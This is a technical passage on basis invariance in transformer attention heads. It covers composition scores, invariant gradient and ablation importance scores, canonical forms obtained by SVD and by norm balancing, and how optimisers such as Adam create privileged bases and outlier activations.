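*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) uses an invariant measure of how much the heads in a model differ from one another. The paper treats each head's W_QK as one long vector, computes the dot products between these vectors after subtracting their mean, and counts how many independent directions they fill. At 2.5 billion parameters, its memory-saving design reached 93.5 per cent of the maximum, compared with 94.0 per cent for standard attention. The paper also reports that individual key matrices concentrate most of their size in a few directions. In a standard head, this kind of finding depends on the basis, because the right choice of A makes all the singular values of W_K equal.

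### Expanding a path from token to token

In a model without normalisation, even a composition score depends on the basis of the residual stream. We can remove this dependence by following the path all the way from tokens to tokens. With W_E, the matrix of input token vectors from the copying score, the expanded product for key-composition is

W_E^T W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E,

which has one row and one column for each vocabulary item. Suppose the earlier head attends only to token b and writes the result at some position. Entry (a, b) is then the amount that this adds to the later head's attention score, before scaling, when the current token is a.

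If we stretch the residual stream by M, the product becomes

(M W_E)^T (M^(-T) W_QK² M^(-1)) (M W_OV¹ M^(-1)) (M W_E),

and every M cancels, as it does in the copying score. In the worked pair of heads, take three tokens whose vectors are the three axes. The expanded matrix has a 4 where the first token meets itself, a 1 where the second meets itself, and zeros elsewhere. If the earlier head is a previous-token head, this is the pattern of an induction circuit, although it doesn't work for the third token. Doubling the first axis of the stream lowers key-composition from 0.825 to 0.566, but the entries stay at 4 and 1. They are in units of attention score, so they need no denominator.

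GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so the full matrix would have about 2.5 billion entries. It is better to keep the factors separate and compute only the rows we need. A useful summary is the share of tokens whose row has its largest entry on the diagonal.

The expansion covers only the direct path from the token vectors. In deeper models, other layers have usually changed the stream before the earlier head reads it. We can then replace W_E with stream vectors recorded from real text. M multiplies these vectors too, so the result still doesn't change. In a model with normalisation, we first fold the learned scales into the weights. The result is robust to reparameterisation, but it describes the chosen tokens or texts rather than the heads in general.

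### Measuring importance by removing a head

Kim offers several replacements for rankings by gradient size. The simplest measures what happens to the output when we remove a component. Let z(x) be the logits for input x, and let z_(−h)(x) be the logits after removing head h's output. The head's score is

I_h = √(average over x of |z(x) − z_(−h)(x)|²).

The score costs one extra run of the texts per head, or 144 runs for GPT-2 small.

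As the earlier audits showed, rescaling doesn't change the ablation-score ranking, and it doesn't change decisions based on that ranking either. In one set of tests, Kim removed the three heads in a layer that ranked highest on each measure. With raw gradients, rescaling changed which heads were selected, and accuracy after removal differed by up to 10.05 percentage points. With the ablation score, rescaling never changed the selection, so the accuracy gap was zero.

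### A gradient score that no change of basis can alter

Removing heads one at a time can be slow, whereas a single backward pass gives gradients for all heads. Kim's quotient-space score uses gradients but removes their dependence on the basis. It is named after the quotient space, in which each orbit is a single point.

Let D_Q and D_K be the gradients of the loss with respect to W_Q and W_K, and let G_Q = W_Q W_Q^T and G_K = W_K W_K^T. With Ψ = D_K W_K^T, the squared score for the query–key pair is

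tr(G_Q^(-1) D_K D_K^T) + tr(G_K^(-1) D_Q D_Q^T) − tr(G_K^(-1) Ψ^T G_Q^(-1) Ψ).

Changing the head basis turns D_K into A D_K and G_Q into A G_Q A^T, so A cancels in the first trace. It cancels in the other two in the same way.

The score is the size of the gradient with respect to W_QK, counting only changes that are possible for a head of this rank. The first trace covers changes made through W_K, the second covers changes made through W_Q, and the third subtracts the overlap between them.

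For the later head in the worked pair, suppose the gradient with respect to W_QK has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 2). Small changes to W_K can affect only the first two rows of W_QK, and small changes to W_Q can affect only its first and third columns. Neither can change the entry of W_QK whose gradient is 3, so the score omits that gradient and equals √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The table compares this score with three other gradient scores.

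| Gradient score | Original weights | Queries doubled, keys halved | After the shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4.69 | 4.92 | 6.48 |
| Each gradient norm multiplied by its matrix norm | 7.68 | 7.68 | 13.42 |
| Raw, after balancing the norms of W_Q and W_K | 4.32 | 4.32 | 5.89 |
| Quotient-space | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The second row gives what Kim calls the path-normalised score. It takes little compute and doesn't change under rescaling, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the matrix grows. Like balancing, it fails when the change of basis stretches some directions more than others.

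Kim proves that the quotient-space score is invariant if W_Q and W_K have full rank and the loss depends on them only through their product. The main results for the 66 GLUE attention audits cover ablation, path normalisation and balancing, but not this score, so the support for it is mathematical. The same formula works for W_O and W_V. In a rotary model, the query–key score is still invariant under the allowed changes of basis, but it loses its interpretation because the loss depends on a different product for each distance between tokens.

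The score also rates only the whole head, not its individual dimensions.

Sometimes we can keep a raw gradient claim by weakening it. Kim shows that if both gradients have full rank, the smallest raw score in the orbit is the square root of 2‖D_Q^T D_K‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. In the example this is 3.46, so the claim that the raw score exceeds 3 is true in every basis, but the claim that it exceeds 4 is true only in some.

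### Fixing the scale by balancing norms

The cheapest fixed form multiplies W_Q by c and divides W_K by c, where

c = √(‖W_K‖ / ‖W_Q‖),

so that both matrices end up with the same norm. Each bias follows its matrix. If someone has already rescaled the head, balancing undoes it.

In Kim's tests, balancing restored identical choices of heads in all 66 single-layer audits and all 14 whole-model audits. Kim also repeatedly removed heads from RoBERTa, recalculating the gradients after each round. With raw gradients, the original and rescaled versions ended 13.48 percentage points apart in accuracy on a paraphrase task, whereas with balancing they followed identical removal schedules. Kim points out, however, that two versions can agree on a set of heads whose removal does serious damage.

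All these tests multiplied the weights by single factors, and balancing removes only that kind of freedom. It still allows rotations and most stretches and shears.

### Fixing the basis by singular values

The singular value decomposition fixes almost everything. It writes W_QK as U Σ V^T, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is diagonal. For a full-rank head, we keep the d_head nonzero singular values and split each one evenly:

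new W_Q = Σ^(1/2) U^T and new W_K = Σ^(1/2) V^T.

The product of the two factors is still U Σ V^T, so the head computes the same function. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* gives the corresponding split for W_OV, with W_O = U Σ^(1/2) and W_V = Σ^(1/2) V^T. *SVD-Attention* (2026) uses the decomposition of each head's W_QK to examine whether all of the matrix's directions are needed for real inputs.

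We don't have to decompose a 768 × 768 matrix. For one head of a model like GPT-2, the steps are:

1. Fold the normalisation layers into the weights.
2. Factor W_Q^T = Q₁R₁ and W_K^T = Q₂R₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ have perpendicular unit columns and R₁ and R₂ are 64 × 64.
3. Decompose the 64 × 64 matrix R₁R₂^T as U' Σ V'^T, with the singular values in descending order.
4. Set U = Q₁U' and V = Q₂V', and form the new W_Q and W_K.
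5. Compute A = (new W_Q) W_Q^T (W_Q W_Q^T)^(-1), then replace b_Q by A b_Q and b_K by A^(-T) b_K.
6. Do the same for W_O and W_V, with their own change of basis B.
7. Check that the model's outputs haven't changed.

The later head in the worked pair shows how this differs from balancing:

| | From the original weights | From the sheared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced W_Q | (1.26, 0, 0), (0, 1.26, 0) | (1.32, 1.32, 0), (0, 1.32, 0) |
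| Balanced W_K | (0, 0, 1.59), (0.80, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1.52), (0.76, 0, −1.52) |
| Norm of each | 1.78 | 2.28 |
| W_Q from singular values | (1.41, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | the same |
| W_K from singular values | (0, 0, 1.41), (1, 0, 0) | the same |
| Norm of each | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The singular-value form also balances the norms, because W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T both equal Σ.

For an autoencoder trained on value vectors, setting W_O = U and W_V = Σ V^T can be better than splitting the singular values evenly between the two matrices. W_O then preserves lengths, so an error in a value vector is the same size as the error it causes in the residual stream. The autoencoder's usual reconstruction loss therefore measures the size of the error passed to the rest of the model.

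### What the singular-value basis leaves free

**Signs.** Each matching pair of singular vectors can have either sign, so a head with 64 singular values has 2⁶⁴ equally valid forms. A stated rule, such as making the largest entry of each column of U positive, removes the choice. That rule depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, so rotating the stream could change the signs. Requiring each direction to have a positive average on a fixed set of texts avoids this, unless the average is zero.

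**Equal singular values.** If m singular values are equal, we can apply the same m × m rotation to the corresponding columns of U and V without changing the matrix. Singular vectors are also unstable when the values are close. Take a matrix with singular values 1.01 and 1 along two axes, and add 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries. This change of about half a per cent turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. Rounding or a little further training could therefore change the individual directions a great deal, while the plane they span stays the same. For a cluster of close values, we should report the subspace.

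Some architectures also allow the residual stream to be rotated. *Toward Manifest Relationality* proposes two ways to handle this. The first describes the tokens in a text by the dot products between their stream vectors, which no rotation changes. The second rotates the stream into the singular-value basis of those vectors, with the same ambiguities about signs and equal singular values. That basis depends on the text, so coordinate 5 in one text needn't correspond to coordinate 5 in another. The paper presents both as theory, without experiments.

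A fixed form can also help test whether two models are equivalent, though it is simpler to match up their heads and compare W_QK and W_OV, because these matrices have no signs to fix. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Curvature Meets Bispectrum*, develop more elaborate invariants for this purpose. They prove that a measure of curvature gives a lower bound on an algebraic invariant in a linearised version of the problem. In tests on models with 4 to 24 heads, the bound held in 98.9 per cent of cases. These invariants can help establish equivalence, but they don't show what any particular head does.

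### Setting the query matrix to the identity

Another fixed form removes W_Q. Stacking the W_Q matrices of all the heads in a GPT-2 layer gives one d × d matrix, S. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) prove in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* that we can replace S with the identity if S is invertible and the model has no normalisation. Each head's query is then 64 coordinates of the residual stream.

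Changing the basis within each head can't turn the stacked query matrix into the identity, because each A mixes only the 64 rows of its own head. Karbevski and Mijoski instead change the basis of the residual stream from x to Sx, where S is the original stacked query matrix. The new query matrix is S S^(-1) = I, and the key and value matrices are also multiplied on the right by S^(-1). Every other matrix that reads from or writes to the stream must change too, and GPT-2 would generally need separate matrices for token vectors and token scores, as it does after folding. We could set the stacked key or value matrix to the identity in the same way.

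A change of basis can normally turn the query matrix into the identity in only one layer at a time, because all layers share one residual stream and each would need it in a different basis. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that all layers can have identity query matrices if the MLP layers replace the stream vector instead of adding to it, or if all layers share the same weights.

They also trained GPT-2-style models from scratch with every query matrix fixed to the identity. These models kept their normalisation layers and ordinary MLP layers, so the theorems don't cover them.

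| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 124 million | 2.944 |
| Standard, with smaller MLP layers | 117 million | 2.955 |
| Identity queries | 117 million | 2.944 |
| Identity queries, with larger MLP layers | 124 million | 2.929 |

The identity models needed smaller attention scores and higher learning rates. Karbevski and Mijoski leave repeated runs with different random seeds to future work. The results suggest that small models can learn well without a trainable query matrix, but they don't show that we can rewrite an existing GPT-2 in this form.

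The identity form has a serious drawback for circuit analysis. S generally stretches the residual stream, so composition scores will differ from those in the original basis. Setting a different layer's queries to the identity would give another set of scores, although the token-to-token matrices stay the same in all these bases.

### Rotary models

Under rotary embeddings, we can't rewrite a head in the singular-value basis of W_QK, because the change of basis would usually mix frequency pairs. We can still decompose W_QK, but its singular directions describe only a token's score with itself.

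An invariant description has to treat each pair separately. Let W_Q,f and W_K,f be the two rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to pair f, and let J be the 2 × 2 matrix that turns a pair by 90 degrees. We define

S_f = W_Q,f^T W_K,f and T_f = W_Q,f^T J W_K,f.

Rotating a pair by the angle tθ_f is the same as multiplying it by cos(tθ_f) I + sin(tθ_f) J. The score at offset t is therefore the sum over all pairs of

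cos(tθ_f) x_i^T S_f x_j + sin(tθ_f) x_i^T T_f x_j.

The allowed changes only scale and rotate each pair, so they commute with J and leave S_f and T_f unchanged. These matrices replace W_QK, which is the sum of the S_f. To quantify the claim that a head matches tokens with its slowest pairs, we add up ‖S_f‖² + ‖T_f‖² over the slow pairs and divide by the total over all pairs.

To fix a basis, we need one scale and one angle per pair:

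1. Scale the pair so that W_Q,f and W_K,f have equal norms.
2. Turn it until the two rows of W_Q,f are perpendicular, with the longer one first.

This leaves one sign per pair undetermined, because a turn of 180 degrees flips both rows. If the two rows have equal length, any angle works, and we can apply the second step to W_K,f instead. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* proves that, under its conditions, the reduced set of changes under rotary embeddings is the full symmetry of a rotary attention layer, so no further freedom remains inside the head.

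The singular-value form of W_OV works as before. Karbevski and Mijoski say their reduction also extends to rotary models, because it changes the basis of the stream before the position rotation acts.

### Why fixed coordinates need not mean anything

A fixed basis makes a result reproducible, but the rule that picks the basis may be unrelated to what the model represents. Koike-Akino's search, for example, looks for the equivalent weights that compress best. In its strictest setting, it saved about 14 kilobytes on SmolLM2-135M, whose compressed file is roughly 208 megabytes. Better compression gives no reason to expect the coordinates of the selected weights to stand for concepts. The result also isn't a canonical form, because the search proceeds step by step from the stored weights and could end elsewhere if it started from another member of the orbit.

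Singular vectors look more meaningful, but they are always perpendicular, and a model's features need not be. Suppose a head matches feature f with itself and feature g with itself, equally strongly, so that W_QK = f f^T + g g^T. If f and g are unit vectors at an angle of 60 degrees, the singular vectors point along f + g, with strength 1.5, and f − g, with strength 0.5, and neither is one of the features. Someone who studied only the first singular vector would see a blend of the two features and might take it for a single concept.

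Kim's analysis shows that, for full-rank matrices, anything that stays the same under every head-basis change is determined by the product, W_QK or W_OV. So the statement that coordinate 1 responds to surnames in the singular-value basis describes the strongest direction of W_QK. It is true of every equivalent model, but under a different rule for fixing the basis, it would describe some other direction.

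Repeating an analysis under a second rule for fixing the basis is useful. If an autoencoder finds a surname feature in the value vectors both when we split the singular values evenly between W_V and W_O and when we put them all in W_V, the feature probably doesn't depend on how we scaled the directions. Those two bases differ only in scale along the same axes, so a random rotation of one of them is a useful third test. If the feature appears only in the basis that training produced, we need to explain that basis.

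## When a preferred basis is a fact about training

Every member of a model's orbit computes the same function, so the function can't explain why training stopped at one member rather than another, but the training procedure may. A procedure that treats individual coordinates specially can leave patterns in the stored weights. A change of basis would remove these patterns, but they are still evidence about training, so we shouldn't dismiss every basis-dependent pattern as meaningless. In weight-sparse training, the patterns arise because the procedure explicitly sets individual entries to zero. Ordinary training can also favour certain coordinates, and the most likely cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

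### How Adam singles out a basis

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. If we rotate the weights, the gradient rotates with them, so the update is the same step written in new coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small batch of examples.

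Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, instead keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient for each weight separately, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, both averages come from a single gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small.

For example, take a head with d_head = 2 and a one-dimensional residual stream. W_Q and W_K are then columns of two numbers, and W_QK is their dot product. We hold W_K fixed at (3, 4) and update W_Q. Suppose the loss currently rises by one for each unit of W_QK, so the gradient with respect to W_Q is also (3, 4). The table shows one step with a learning rate of 0.1, in the original basis and after a rotation whose matrix has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

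| | Original basis | Rotated basis |
|---|---|---|
| W_K, and the gradient for W_Q | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Gradient-descent step | (−0.3, −0.4) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Resulting change in W_QK | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Adam step | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Resulting change in W_QK | −0.7 | −0.5 |

Gradient descent changes W_QK by the same amount in both bases, but Adam does not, so two equivalent copies of the model are no longer equivalent after one Adam update.

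Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that Adam treats a model the same way after a change of basis that only reorders its coordinates or flips their signs. Adam can therefore favour weights in which one coordinate is much larger than the others, but nothing in its update rule favours coordinate 12 over coordinate 13.

Singh also works out which optimisers respect rotations. To respect them, a rule that uses only the current gradient D of W_Q must multiply D on the right by a matrix that depends only on D^T D, which rotations inside the head leave unchanged. Optimisers that also use past gradients need a separate argument. The optimisers that respect rotations include SGD with momentum, Shampoo, and Muon, which sets all the nonzero singular values of an averaged gradient to one. Scalar-Adam, a variant of Adam, also respects them because it divides every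 coordinate by the same number.

Rotating the basis doesn't change how gradient descent updates W_QK, but other changes of basis can. If we double the queries and halve the keys in the example, W_K becomes (1.5, 2), and gradient descent changes W_QK by only −0.625. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent keeps W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T constant, a conservation law of the kind that Nguyen and Montúfar derive for attention layers. An imbalance between query and key weights at the start of training can therefore persist. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually removes this imbalance, but it doesn't favour any rotation.

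*Do Words Matter?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, notes that the initial weights can favour a basis too. Independent normal random numbers favour no direction, but uniform random numbers fill a cube, which looks different after a rotation.

### Training equivalent copies of one model

Singh measured the effect in attention heads by training pairs of small two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 47. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one had randomly rotated queries and keys in each head. A control pair differed only by a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷ in the weights.

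After one step with Adam, the rotated pair's logits differed about ten thousand times as much as the control pair's. By the end of training, the rotated pair's W_QK matrices differed by 56 per cent in Frobenius norm. With SGD and scalar-Adam, rotated pairs stayed as close as control pairs. With Muon, rotated pairs diverged later in training, but so did control pairs, which suggests numerical instability.

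The basis in which Adam trains a head thus affects even W_QK, which no change of head basis can alter after training. Adam also spread the change in W_QK over more directions than the other optimisers did, with an effective rank of 17.1, compared with 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 12.3 for SGD.

### Privileged bases in the residual stream

The best-known coordinate pattern is in the residual stream, where Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. If the basis were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length in each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1,280. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch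 of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

They also wanted a measure without an arbitrary threshold, and chose kurtosis. For one stream vector, this is the average fourth power of the coordinates, after subtracting their mean, divided by the square of their average squared value. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent normal numbers, so their kurtosis is close to 3. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of 1,278. Averaged over many tokens, the model's kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation of the same vectors it was almost exactly 3. A high kurtosis indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features could have normally distributed coordinates even in a privileged basis.

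Elhage and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **LayerNorm.** They trained a model whose normalisation didn't subtract the mean and had one learned scale for all coordinates, so that it treated every direction alike. The kurtosis was as high as before, or higher.
- **Rounding in the forward pass.** They rotated the weights of this trained model. The loss barely changed, and different random seeds made a much larger difference.
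- **Rounding during training.** They trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model.

In both rotated models, the kurtosis of the residual stream itself was close to 3. When the vectors were rotated back into the basis in which the layers compute, the outliers reappeared in the model with one shared rotation, but only small traces of them remained in the model with independent rotations. The outliers therefore follow the basis of the weight matrices and become strong only when the layers share that basis. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the basis, but they called this provisional.

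### Outlier dimensions and the choice of optimiser

Later experiments changed the optimiser. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which runs Adam on gradients rotated by an orthogonal matrix, and finds that it almost eliminates the outlier activations. In the models with outliers, the largest weights belonged to the same coordinates as the outlier activations. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) finds that Adam and AdaFactor, a related optimiser, give lower kurtosis when they work in rotated coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) follows the outliers through training and also attributes their alignment with coordinates to the optimiser, not the architecture.

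Results from larger models are harder to interpret. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters that was trained with Muon on a trillion tokens and designed to avoid outliers. With its weights quantised to four bits, it performed much better than an Adam-trained model. But its designers had also changed the normalisation and added a projection after the token embedding, so the optimiser's share of the improvement is unknown.

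Architecture affects how large the outliers become. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports kurtosis above 30 in parts of Qwen2.5, which uses softmax attention, and below 10 in models with linear attention, which has no softmax. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reviews work that attributes outliers to normalisation layers or to token frequency in the training data. These explanations are compatible with a role for Adam. A softmax over dot products can lead a model to produce a very long vector, but it does not favour vectors that lie along a coordinate axis.

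A long vector can also have a function. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most extreme outliers as implicit bias terms, because they hardly change with the input. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that outlier dimensions in the last layer help models predict frequent tokens. Claims like these remain true after a rotation if we state them as claims about directions, so we need training to explain only why the vector aligns with a single axis.

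The standard basis can also make training faster. Maes and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters while Adam worked in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotating all the parameters together slowed training by 16 per cent, and it slowed a small image classifier's training by 96 per cent. Rotating only among the weights that feed one output neuron didn't slow training. Rotations computed from the singular vectors of the gradients made training faster than it was in the standard basis, so the standard basis helps Adam but isn't the best one.

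### Giving attention heads a preferred direction

Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) deliberately add a preferred direction to each head in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*. They give each head an untrained query bias and value bias, drawing new biases for every training batch and using the average biases after training. Each coordinate of the query bias has a mean of 0.5. The random variation is needed because a single fixed direction would still allow rotations around it.

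Their main aim was to improve Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser that treats training as frictionless motion. The rotational symmetry of a head means that angular momentum is conserved, as in physics. Since the total energy is fixed, energy that goes into rotating the weights inside a head isn't available for reducing the loss.

Silverstein and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 small on 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives the best validation loss from two random seeds, with a mean of zero for the value bias.

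| Optimiser | No biases | Untrained random biases |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The three optimisers that improved are at least approximately rotation-equivariant. AdamW, which already has a preferred basis, got worse. This fits the theory, but two other results weaken the case for it. The models in the table used an unusual nonlinear function in their MLP layers. With the more common GELU, ECD's average gain was only 0.03, compared with 0.49 in a similar test with the unusual function. Ordinary trained biases, which don't break the symmetry because they can rotate with the weights, gave losses of 3.36 for ECD, 3.38 for SOAP, 3.30 for SGD and 3.00 for AdamW. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that much of the benefit may therefore come from having biases at all.

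The interpretability claim concerns the query bias. It adds b_Q^T k_j to the attention score of source position j, whatever the current token is, so a head can favour a class of tokens by aligning their keys with b_Q. In ECD models trained with the biases, the average cosine between the mean query bias and the best-aligned keys was 0.73. In models without them it was 0.49, about what random orientation would give. One first-layer head favoured words such as "Considering" and "Given" over word fragments such as "oll". Accuracy on a set of simple logic puzzles rose by 4.8 percentage points on average, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Models that favoured punctuation more strongly tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.72 across only 11 models.

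These token preferences don't depend on the basis of the finished model, and we could publish each one as the stream direction W_K^T b_Q. The same calculation works for GPT-2, whose query biases are trained. Untrained biases have the advantage that researchers know their average direction before training starts.

### Comparing trained weights with random rotations

Suppose a few entries of a head's W_Q and W_K are much larger than the rest. To find out whether training favoured the head's coordinates, we can compare the stored weights with random rotations of the same weights:

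1. Choose a statistic that rotations can change, such as the sum of the fourth powers of all entries.
2. Compute the statistic for the trained weights.
3. Draw 999 uniform random rotations. Apply each one to both W_Q and W_K, and recompute the statistic.
4. Count how many rotations give a value at least as extreme as the trained one, add one, and divide by 1,000.

The result is a valid p-value if the initial weights favour no direction, rotating the weights rotates the optimiser's updates in the same way, and the rotations don't change what the network computes. Training is then as likely to end at any rotated version of the weights as at the version it produced, so the trained value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest of the 1,000 values. A very small p-value is evidence that at least one of these conditions is false.

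In the worked pair of heads, the fourth powers of the entries in the later head's W_Q and W_K add up to 19. A rotation by 45 degrees lowers the sum to 9.5, and the average over all rotations is 14.25. The stored basis gives the largest sum any rotation can reach, as expected for matrices chosen to contain many zeros.

A significance test is appropriate here, unlike in an audit for basis-dependence, because we want to know whether the stored basis is unusual among equivalent ones. In GPT-2 small, testing the query–key and value–output pairs of all 144 heads gives 288 p-values, and about three would fall below 0.01 by chance.

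The random changes of basis must be rotations, because even gradient descent trains stretched copies of a model differently. In a rotary model, the rotations must stay within frequency pairs. For the residual stream, we first fold the learned scales into the weights and then use only rotations compatible with the normalisation. But if the model had a separate scale for each coordinate during training, an extreme value could come from those scales rather than from the optimiser. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model with a single scale.

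An extreme value supports the claim that something in the model's history favoured these coordinates. The cause could be the optimiser, the initial weights or a penalty on individual entries. Someone may also have rewritten the weights after training, for example to compress them. To identify the cause, we have to train again with one factor changed. If Adam caused the pattern, running it in rotated coordinates should move or remove the pattern.

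An extreme value isn't evidence that the model's computation depends on the basis, because all 999 rotated copies give the same outputs as the original even though their statistics are ordinary. If coordinate 12 of the keys carries an unusually clean signal about the preceding token, we can say that training placed the signal on one axis, but not that the head depends on its being there.

An ordinary value of one statistic doesn't show that training treated all directions alike, since another statistic might reveal a pattern. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon. Their weight distributions were nearly identical, but the Muon models had lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks. The comparison is therefore worth repeating on activations, by rotating the vectors the model computes on real text.

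## What an unchanged composition score does and does not show

A claim about a model's internal computation has to hold for every equivalent set of weights, so a number that differs between those sets can't establish it. A number that is the same for all of them can still be of little use for understanding what the model does. For example, the rank of W_QK is the same in every equivalent set, but it is 64 for every head in GPT-2 small, so it can't be used to distinguish an induction head from any other.

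A composition score uses only the weights, but the signal that passes between two heads also depends on the vectors in the residual stream. The score can therefore be high for a path the model never uses and low for one that determines its output.

### A high score on an unused path

In the worked pair of heads, key-composition is 0.825. Suppose the earlier head attends only to position m, and leave out normalisation. What it writes then adds

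x_i^T W_QK² W_OV¹ x_m = 4 x_i1 x_m1 + x_i2 x_m2

to the later head's attention score, where x_i1 is the first coordinate of x_i, and so on. The third coordinate doesn't appear. If real text only ever produces stream vectors along the third axis, the earlier head writes nothing, and we can remove it without changing any output. Yet 0.825 is the highest score possible for matrices with these singular values, and the Projection Kernel is at its maximum of 2.

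A path can also carry a large signal that has no effect. If every stream vector has a first coordinate of 1 and a second coordinate of 0, the path adds 4 to the attention score of every source position. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

### A low score on a decisive path

Suppose that, in two heads of the size used in GPT-2 small, the earlier head writes along 64 perpendicular directions and the later head's keys read along 64, all with strengths close to 1. The heads share one direction, and all their other directions are perpendicular. The norm of W_QK² W_OV¹ is then about 1, and each factor has a norm of about √64 = 8, so key-composition is about 1/(8 × 8) ≈ 0.016, less than half the 0.036 expected for randomly oriented heads. The Projection Kernel is 1, compared with a random average of 5.33.

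Suppose the earlier head writes a component of 8 along the shared direction at one source position, and the current token's vector has a component of 10 along the direction that W_QK² pairs with it. The path then adds 80 to the attention score, or 10 after division by √64, which multiplies the position's weight in the softmax by e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the position would otherwise have the same score as 1,000 others, its share of the attention rises from 0.1 to 96 per cent. If the later head copies the token it attends to, this path determines the prediction. Components of this size are possible because LayerNorm gives each vector a length of √768 ≈ 28 before applying its learned scale.

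### How well scores recover a known circuit

To find out how often scores are misleading in trained models, we need a circuit established by other means. The usual choice is the circuit for indirect-object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, inhibition heads pass this information on, and name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

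Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, using these classes and adding more previous-token and induction heads. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers by each measure and checked how many labelled heads appeared near the top. Precision is the share of selected heads that have a label, and recall is the share of labelled heads selected so far. The area under the precision–recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be about 0.25 for a random one, because a quarter of the heads have labels.

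| Measure | GPT-2 small, queries | GPT-2 small, keys | GPT-2 small, values | GPT-2 small, average | BLOOM-560M, average | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simplified score (single factors) | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
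| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

The last two rows show general-purpose measures of similarity between matrices. The Projection Kernel has the best average in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the composition score does little better than chance on average, and slightly worse for queries. But the test used raw weights, and folding changes the strongest connections, so scores from folded weights might do better or worse.

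Other measures outperform the Projection Kernel for some kinds of connection. In GPT-2 small, Procrustes similarity and linear CKA do much better for values. Linear CKA also leads for values in BLOOM-560M (0.193 against 0.164). In Qwen2, the simplified score leads for keys (0.379 against 0.369) and the composition score leads for values (0.156 against 0.137).

The simplified score depends on the head basis. CKA and Procrustes similarity presumably do too when they compare single weight matrices, because rotations leave both unchanged but stretches do not. A basis-dependent measure can be a better guide to a circuit than an invariant one, perhaps because training leaves traces in the stored basis. It can suggest where to look, but it could point to different places in an equivalent copy of the model.

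The Projection Kernel and the composition score largely agree across all pairs, with rank correlations of 0.844 to 0.885. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on at least one measure, the correlations fall to between −0.251 and 0.186. Selecting pairs this way itself lowers the correlation, so these figures exaggerate the disagreement. Still, many pairs in the top 3 per cent by composition score but not by Projection Kernel had a small Projection Kernel.

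The two measures also differ in the two-layer model, where one of the two expected pairs has a low key-composition score but a high Projection Kernel score. Changing the head basis will not remove this difference, but path patching could show whether the induction head uses the previous-token head in that pair.

Yamagiwa and colleagues point out several limits of their comparison:

- The annotations come from one task, so a measure gets no credit for finding a real connection that serves another task.
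- All three models have fewer than a billion parameters.
- The measures ignore MLP layers, which may pass on or alter what a head writes.
- Each head has one label, although some heads do several jobs. L10H7 counts as a negative name mover but also behaves like an induction head.

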